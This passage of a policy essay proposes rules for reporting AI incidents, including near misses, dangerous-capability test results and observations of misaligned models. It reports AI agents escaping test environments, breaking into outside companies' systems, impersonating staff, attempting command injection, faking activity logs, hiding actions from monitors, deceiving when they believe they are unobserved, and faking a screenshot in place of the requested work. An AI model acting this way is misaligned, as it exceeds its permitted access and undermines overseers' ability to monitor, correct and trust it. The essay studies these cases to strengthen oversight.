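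Aviation's waiver of penalties excludes accidents, and a safe harbour for AI companies could sensibly have a similar limit. It could shield a company from penalties for near misses it reports promptly, but not for harm that follows if it continues without fixing the problem. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have safely reported its agents' unauthorised internet access in May, but it would have had no protection for the July breach. The earlier report would also have made its failure to act look worse.

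A generous safe harbour might also bring back excessive reporting, because companies would report everything to gain immunity. Takáts, by contrast, recommends a safe harbour meant to reduce excessive reporting by banks. It would exempt banks with good reporting records from fines for a time, so that they felt less need to report harmless transfers.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

In Case B, a test suggested that a model might help untrained people with a weapons-related task. A full report would list the steps on which the model helped most, the questions that produced useful answers and the safeguards that failed. A regulator needs these details to judge the result, but someone trying to build a weapon could use them to choose a model, avoid dead ends and copy the successful questions.

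Waiting often makes it safer to publish the details of a software flaw. In Case A, the developer can publish how the agent got in with much less risk once the company has closed the hole it used. But details of a model's dangerous capability may stay dangerous for years, because the capability remains in every copy of the model, including stolen or released copies that the developer cannot repair.

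The formula can account for this danger. A finding can be worth reporting to a regulator but too dangerous to publish. At a probability of one in a million, the $13 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $13 million. A confidential report that averts 1% of that loss saves $130,000, which is $30,000 more than the report costs. If publishing the same report would make the disaster 2% more likely, it would add $260,000 to the expected loss and turn the $30,000 gain into a $230,000 loss.

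Developers already share some findings with one another on restricted terms. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 that lets recipients use information about dangerous capabilities only for listed safety purposes, such as improving tests and safeguards. The Forum warns that companies will withhold information if sharing it through such a channel can trigger a separate duty to report. That is a good reason to protect the channel from penalties, but not to exempt a serious finding from reporting because the developer has already told its competitors.

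Confidentiality can also weaken accountability, because it can hide a regulator's inaction or spare a company embarrassment. In Case B, the developer could usually publish that it had run a weapons test, how uncertain the result was and what it did next, without revealing the task or the questions. Even this might help a thief identify which model is worth stealing, so the regulator should be able to approve a delay in publication.

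The regulator's files would be a target too. FinCEN gives 464 agencies access to its search tool, which may suit bank records but would be reckless for results about weapons. The developer could instead send the regulator a short notice that a finding exists, and a few cleared officials could read the full results at the developer's offices.

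## Possible rules for near misses, capability findings and misalignment observations

GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum agree that near misses can provide useful safety information, but disagree about whether the law should make developers report them.

### The dispute over near misses

GovAI published its proposals in September 2026, after the first breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic had become public. It argues that under current rules, an incident could reveal an important safety failure without anyone having to report it or tell other developers what went wrong. The proposals would require developers to report near misses, and would cover events during training, evaluation and internal use, where many of this year's breakouts began.

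Besides reporting, GovAI wants independent investigations of serious near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and plans for fixing whatever failed. It would try out safe harbours to encourage candour. It also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. These would have helped Hugging Face, which spent at least five days dealing with an attacker it could not identify, even if OpenAI had reported nothing.

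In May, before the Hugging Face breach, the Frontier Model Forum said that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than a reporting duty, mainly because a broad duty would produce so many reports that officials would miss the serious ones. It also expects companies to interpret a vague duty differently, which would make their reports hard to compare. And it fears that a duty would lead companies to share fewer early warnings with one another.

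Whether there would be too many reports depends on how the law defines a near miss. The Forum would be right if the definition covered anything that could have caused harm. But Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found only four cases of unauthorised access to real systems, and California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If ten developers each had 100 such events a year, one official could read all 1,000 short notices in about two weeks, at five minutes each. The true number could be much higher, because companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September, and it is unclear how many involved an agent entering a real system.

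The comparability argument is stronger against voluntary reporting, where each company decides what counts as a near miss and whether to report it. It is a good reason to define near misses precisely, which the Forum also wants.

A company will share less with its competitors if sharing can create a legal duty to report to the government. Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by making the duty depend on the event itself. A developer whose agent broke into another company's system would then have to notify the regulator whether or not it had told anyone else. The developer's messages to competitors could still become evidence in a lawsuit, so it might also need a safe harbour for them.

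The industry's own channel for sharing information, an agreement between the Frontier Model Forum's members, also has gaps. It covers vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to manipulate a model, and capabilities of concern. An agent's escape does not clearly fit any of these categories, although it might be evidence that the agent can operate autonomously. In May, only six companies were sharing information this way, and the Forum was still exploring how to include governments. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements but gives no figures.

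Voluntary public disclosure has sometimes been slow. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting. One suggestion in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but leave reporting of near misses voluntary. A biological threat that harms nobody is itself a near miss, so even this proposal would require reports of some near misses, and the disagreement is over which ones to include.

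### Near misses: what happened or what might have happened

A law could define a reportable near miss by what might have happened. Ortega objects that the OECD's version of this test, whether an event "could plausibly lead" to serious harm, is too hard to apply quickly. Suppose a developer learns that someone will use its system to help overload a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. Whether this could endanger anyone depends on how the plant works, and the developer may have nobody on call who knows.

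A list of events is easier to use. Ortega points out that US laboratories doing genetic engineering must notify the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, even if the spill came nowhere near making anyone ill. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agent reaching an outside system through an action it was not instructed to take. That would cover Case A, in which an agent under test entered another company's system.

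But this wording would also cover trivial mistakes. Bloomberg Government mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. The wording would cover this purchase because it was uninstructed and reached a shop's computers, but regulators don't need a report of it.

"Uninstructed" can also exclude too much. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes a test in October in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of the research group Epoch AI for answers that did not exist, impersonated Epoch's staff and tried to inject commands into its database. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they twice worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one, though nobody was harmed.

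Trajectory had told the agents to persist, but not to attack a website, so their actions were probably uninstructed under the federal definition. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could still give its agents very broad instructions and argue that the agents had followed them.

A better trigger would not depend on the instructions. Developers could have to report whenever an agent does one of the following:

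- gets past a barrier on someone else's system without the owner's permission, or tries to, for example by using a stolen password or a false identity;
- acts on an outside system after leaving an environment that was supposed to contain it.

The egg purchase would not qualify if the user had given the agent access to the shop. The attack on Epoch's website and the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed would both qualify. The rule would also cover agents hijacked by an attacker, which the federal definition of a control incident excludes. Theft of a model's weights also belongs on the list, because a report filed only after harm occurred would be useless.

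The law also has to specify who reports. Trajectory is an evaluation firm, so a duty that applied only to frontier developers would not cover it. The law could require evaluators to tell both the affected company and the model's developer, and the developer could then notify the regulator. This would still miss some events. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) proposes extending reporting to everyone who supplies or deploys a model, because developers cannot easily see what happens to models whose weights anyone can download.

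Gomez and colleagues' system sends an alert about a near miss if it reveals a failure that also affects other systems or countries. In their trial, this worked for a platform for AI agents that had exposed its database. The actual harm rated two or three on their five-point scale, but someone who exploited the flaw could have raised it to four or five. This rule suits a regulator deciding which warnings to pass on, but it suits a developer less well because developers usually cannot tell whether their competitors have the same flaw.

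### Capability findings: who sets the threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two kinds of threshold in developers' safety frameworks. The first, an enabling capability threshold, is the point at which a model could enable extreme harm if its developer released it without extra safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the developer applies the second threshold to decide whether the model is safe enough to release or train further with safeguards in place.

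The enabling threshold is the better trigger for a report because the other threshold depends on safeguards that may not work. But a rule that applied only when a model had definitely crossed the enabling threshold would miss many uncertain results, including Case B, in which a model may have helped novices with a weapons task.

Suppose the threshold is a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of novices who complete the task. In a trial, 14 of 40 novices succeed with the model, compared with 8 of 40 without it. The rise of 15 points is below the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 34, so the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

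If the law required a report whenever a developer could not rule out a rise of 20 points or more, this result would be reportable. The rule would not cover every small trial. If 8 people had succeeded in each group, the upper end of the interval would have been about 18 points, and no report would be required. But if the model's true effect were 15 points, the developer would need about 600 people in each group to show that the rise was below 20. Few companies would run such a large trial to avoid sending a short notice.

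Gomez and colleagues would escalate immediately if a model helped with a mass-casualty weapon, but they mean real use, not tests before release. Case B would therefore need its own trigger.

A trigger based on the developer's own framework gives the developer a reason to set a high threshold or leave it vague. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) found that Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would put a model in its next safety level. xAI had named its tests, but not the scores that would require it to act.

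Companies' frameworks also differed on how often to test. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient algorithms) doubled. Anthropic's framework called for them after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. A company that tests less often will have fewer findings to report, so a reporting law should also set a minimum testing schedule.

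Governments are starting to claim a larger role. The Governor of California's November recommendations would have the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that government must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. It lists the lack of risk thresholds and the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

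Officials know less than developers about what the tests measure, and a threshold written into a statute could soon be out of date. A regulator could instead set a minimum for each type of capability and review it every year. A company's own threshold would apply if it was stricter. As Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, the level that requires a report should be well below the level that requires a pause. A company would then have less to fear from reporting an ambiguous result.

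Frameworks also change, sometimes for good reasons. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all revised theirs as their understanding of the risks developed. It also warns of "risk creep" when companies measure a new model's risk against the risk from models already available. If a rule allows each release to add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases can multiply that risk by about 2.6 without breaking the rule.

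Changing a framework should not make an earlier finding unreportable. For a year after a change, a developer could apply both versions and report any result that crossed either threshold. It could also be required to tell the regulator which past results would have been reportable under one version but not the other. These rules would add little work for a developer that had changed its framework for good reasons, and would make it obvious when a developer had raised a threshold to just above its latest test result.

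### Misalignment observations: severity and recurrence

A regulator would learn very little if developers filed a separate report every time a model cheated, even when the cheating was deceptive. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes one such case that METR reported, in which a model was supposed to update a web app but took a screenshot of a fake version instead.

Severity here would be better measured by how the model affected its overseers' ability to monitor and stop it than by the damage done, because the most worrying acts may cause no harm. A rule could require prompt notice of even a single case in which a model disabled a monitor, falsified a security log, copied its own weights or resisted a shutdown. That rule would cover the faked activity logs in the Hugging Face breach but not the fake screenshot.

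For lesser acts, recurrence matters more. Unlike air crash investigators, developers can run the same model in the same situation again. If the model hides the same action in 30 out of 100 runs, the first case was not a one-off. If it never does so in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so developers should not treat a failure to reproduce the behaviour as proof that it has gone.

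Gomez and colleagues suggest an abnormal rise in frequency as the trigger for continuing problems, but this trigger needs a definite cut-off. Banks expect some losses from fraud and investigate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer could likewise set a tolerance for how often hidden actions occur and investigate when they exceed it.

Suppose the count in Case C, three hidden actions in 200,000 sessions, is normal, and the developer must send a notice if it finds eight or more in a later batch of the same size. This rule would cause a false alarm in only about 1% of batches. But if the true rate doubled, the developer would detect the change in only about a quarter of batches. With batches of 2 million sessions, a threshold of 44 hidden actions would have about the same false alarm rate and catch a doubling about 99% of the time. Small developers may therefore need to combine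 several months of data.

A tolerance can also make bad behaviour seem acceptable. If hidden actions slowly became more common and the developer updated the baseline every quarter, the increase might never exceed the tolerance. The regulator should keep the original baseline and require a good reason for changing it.

### When the model knows it is a test

SB 53 exempts deception from reporting if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exemption makes sense if researchers expect the deception and it reveals little about ordinary use. Both assumptions are weaker if a model can tell it is in a test. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, have incentives to mislead testers and incident investigators. They add that science lacks reliable methods for minimising the problem.

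Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but deceives its overseers in 2% of the tests it mistakes for real work. The developer would measure a deception rate of 0.2% across all tests. If the model treats real work in the same way as the tests it fails to recognise, its deception rate in real work is 2%, ten times higher. In that case, the exception would leave out the few deceptions seen in tests, which are some of the best evidence about real use.

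A test result can also exaggerate the danger if the model deceives because it recognises the test and treats it as a role-play. Researchers may not be able to tell whether a result exaggerates or understates the danger.

Removing the exception entirely would put the heaviest burden on the developers that test most thoroughly. A reasonable compromise is to let developers report these results as totals instead of filing a report for each one, and to include the number of tests and how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. They would have to send a separate notice if the model affected anything outside the test, or if the result contradicted something the developer had told the regulator or the public.

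### Grouping related events

Several minor events can be serious together, as OpenAI's warning signs in May and July were. Gomez and colleagues propose assessing incidents as a group if they share a technical, capability-related or contextual cause and occur within a set period, which would vary by cause. The capability category could be useful when two events involve different software faults but the same skill, such as finding ways around network restrictions.

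The length of the period determines which events are grouped together. The outage at OpenAI came 39 days after an agent gained internet access and 53 days after agents began leaving one another messages. A 30-day period would have left the outage on its own, while a 90-day period would have included all three events. Longer periods will also group more unrelated events, but that does little harm if grouping only means that someone looks at them together.

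Grouping also needs a measurable trigger. The EU's rules for financial firms include thresholds for computer incidents, such as when an incident affects more than 10% of users, lasts more than 24 hours, or causes losses above €100,000. For AI agents, lawmakers could use the number of outside systems the agents reached and how long they acted before anyone noticed. An engineer can find both figures in a log without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

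No single developer can recognise a pattern that extends across the industry. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that recognising one requires shared definitions, compatible records and agreements to exchange data. Some of the manipulation campaigns they studied left no sign in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. A regulator would therefore need to accept information from outsiders and compare it with developers' notices.

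### Tying reports to a safety argument

Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This is a structured argument that the system does not pose unacceptable risks to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

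For example, a developer might claim that its system cannot meaningfully help someone without hacking expertise to intercept communications at a power company. If the developer then found the system coaching an attacker through such an operation at an electricity substation, the claim would clearly be false. It would have to report this even if the attack failed.

This approach has an advantage over a fixed list because it can cover all three kinds of observation. Case A weakens a claim that the test environment is sealed, Case B weakens a claim that the model cannot help novices with weapons, and Case C weakens a claim that the monitors detect what the model does. The developer also does much of the thinking in advance, when it has time to consult experts.

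However, Ortega's proposal as written would cover none of the three cases, because it applies only to systems in public use. Ortega accepts that developers could also write such arguments for systems used internally, and this year's incidents are a strong reason to require them to.

Ortega also admits that the proposal encourages companies to make as few claims as possible. The suggested remedy is for the agency to review each argument before release and insist on certain broad claims, such as that the system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. That would help, but claims this broad bring back some of the vagueness the proposal was meant to avoid.

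It is also unsettled how much an event must weaken a claim to require a report. One workable standard would be to require a report if the developer could no longer honestly make the same claim. In the earlier example, two failures in 100 uses raised a safeguard's estimated failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 370. A developer that had claimed a rate below 1 in 500 could no longer do so and would have to report the failures.

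A list and a safety argument work well together because the list sets a minimum that a company cannot avoid by claiming less, and the safety argument can cover failures that nobody thought to list.

### A tiered rule

A single rule could cover these triggers and set different duties for different events. The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA already treats telling affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public as separate practices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice, says that how California triages incident information is one of the early choices that will shape the state's risk management for years.

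Under the rule, a developer would log every escape, capability test and misaligned act it found, including those too minor to report. It would send the regulator a short notice within 72 hours of an event on the list, a capability result that did not rule out a crossed threshold, or an event that made one of its safety claims false. The 72 hours would start when staff first saw what had happened, even if they did not yet know why. Lesser misaligned acts would go into a quarterly report unless they exceeded the tolerance.

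| | Case A: agent under test enters an outside company's system | Case B: uncertain sign that a model helps novices with a weapons task | Case C: model hides three actions in 200,000 internal sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer logs | The agent's instructions and actions, and the safeguard that failed | The test design, the full results and any sign that the model recognised the test | The three sessions, the total number of sessions and how staff found the hidden actions |
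| What the regulator receives | A notice within 72 hours, then a full report if it asks for one | A notice within 72 hours of the first analysis, with the full results available at the developer's offices | An entry in the quarterly report |
| Who else hears privately | The outside company, immediately | Other developers, if the regulator agrees that sharing is safe | Other developers, so that they can check their own monitors |
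| What the public learns | A general account, once the outside company has closed the hole | That the test took place, how uncertain the result was and what the developer did next, unless the regulator approves a delay | The rate of hidden actions, 15 per million sessions, in an annual report |

Small changes in the facts would change how these cases are treated. If the agent in Case A had looked for a way out and found none, the developer would only log the attempt, unless the developer had claimed that the agent would not try. If the whole interval in Case B had been below the threshold, the developer would only log the result. Case C would require a notice within 72 hours if the model had switched off a monitor, or if one of the actions it hid had been a break-in.

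The log lets an inspector check what the developer chose not to report. If a developer logged 40 attempted escapes and reported none, the inspector could read all 40 and decide whether the developer had applied the rule honestly. GovAI's proposal on preserving data matters for the same reason, because a developer that deleted its records after two weeks, as Google did with its social network, would leave little to inspect.

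The regulator will probably get parts of the first list wrong. Hoefer expects a collection of reports to show which events look alarming in testing but rarely lead to harm. After a year or two, the regulator could move those events from notices to the quarterly report, and require notices for any events that had proved more serious than they first looked.
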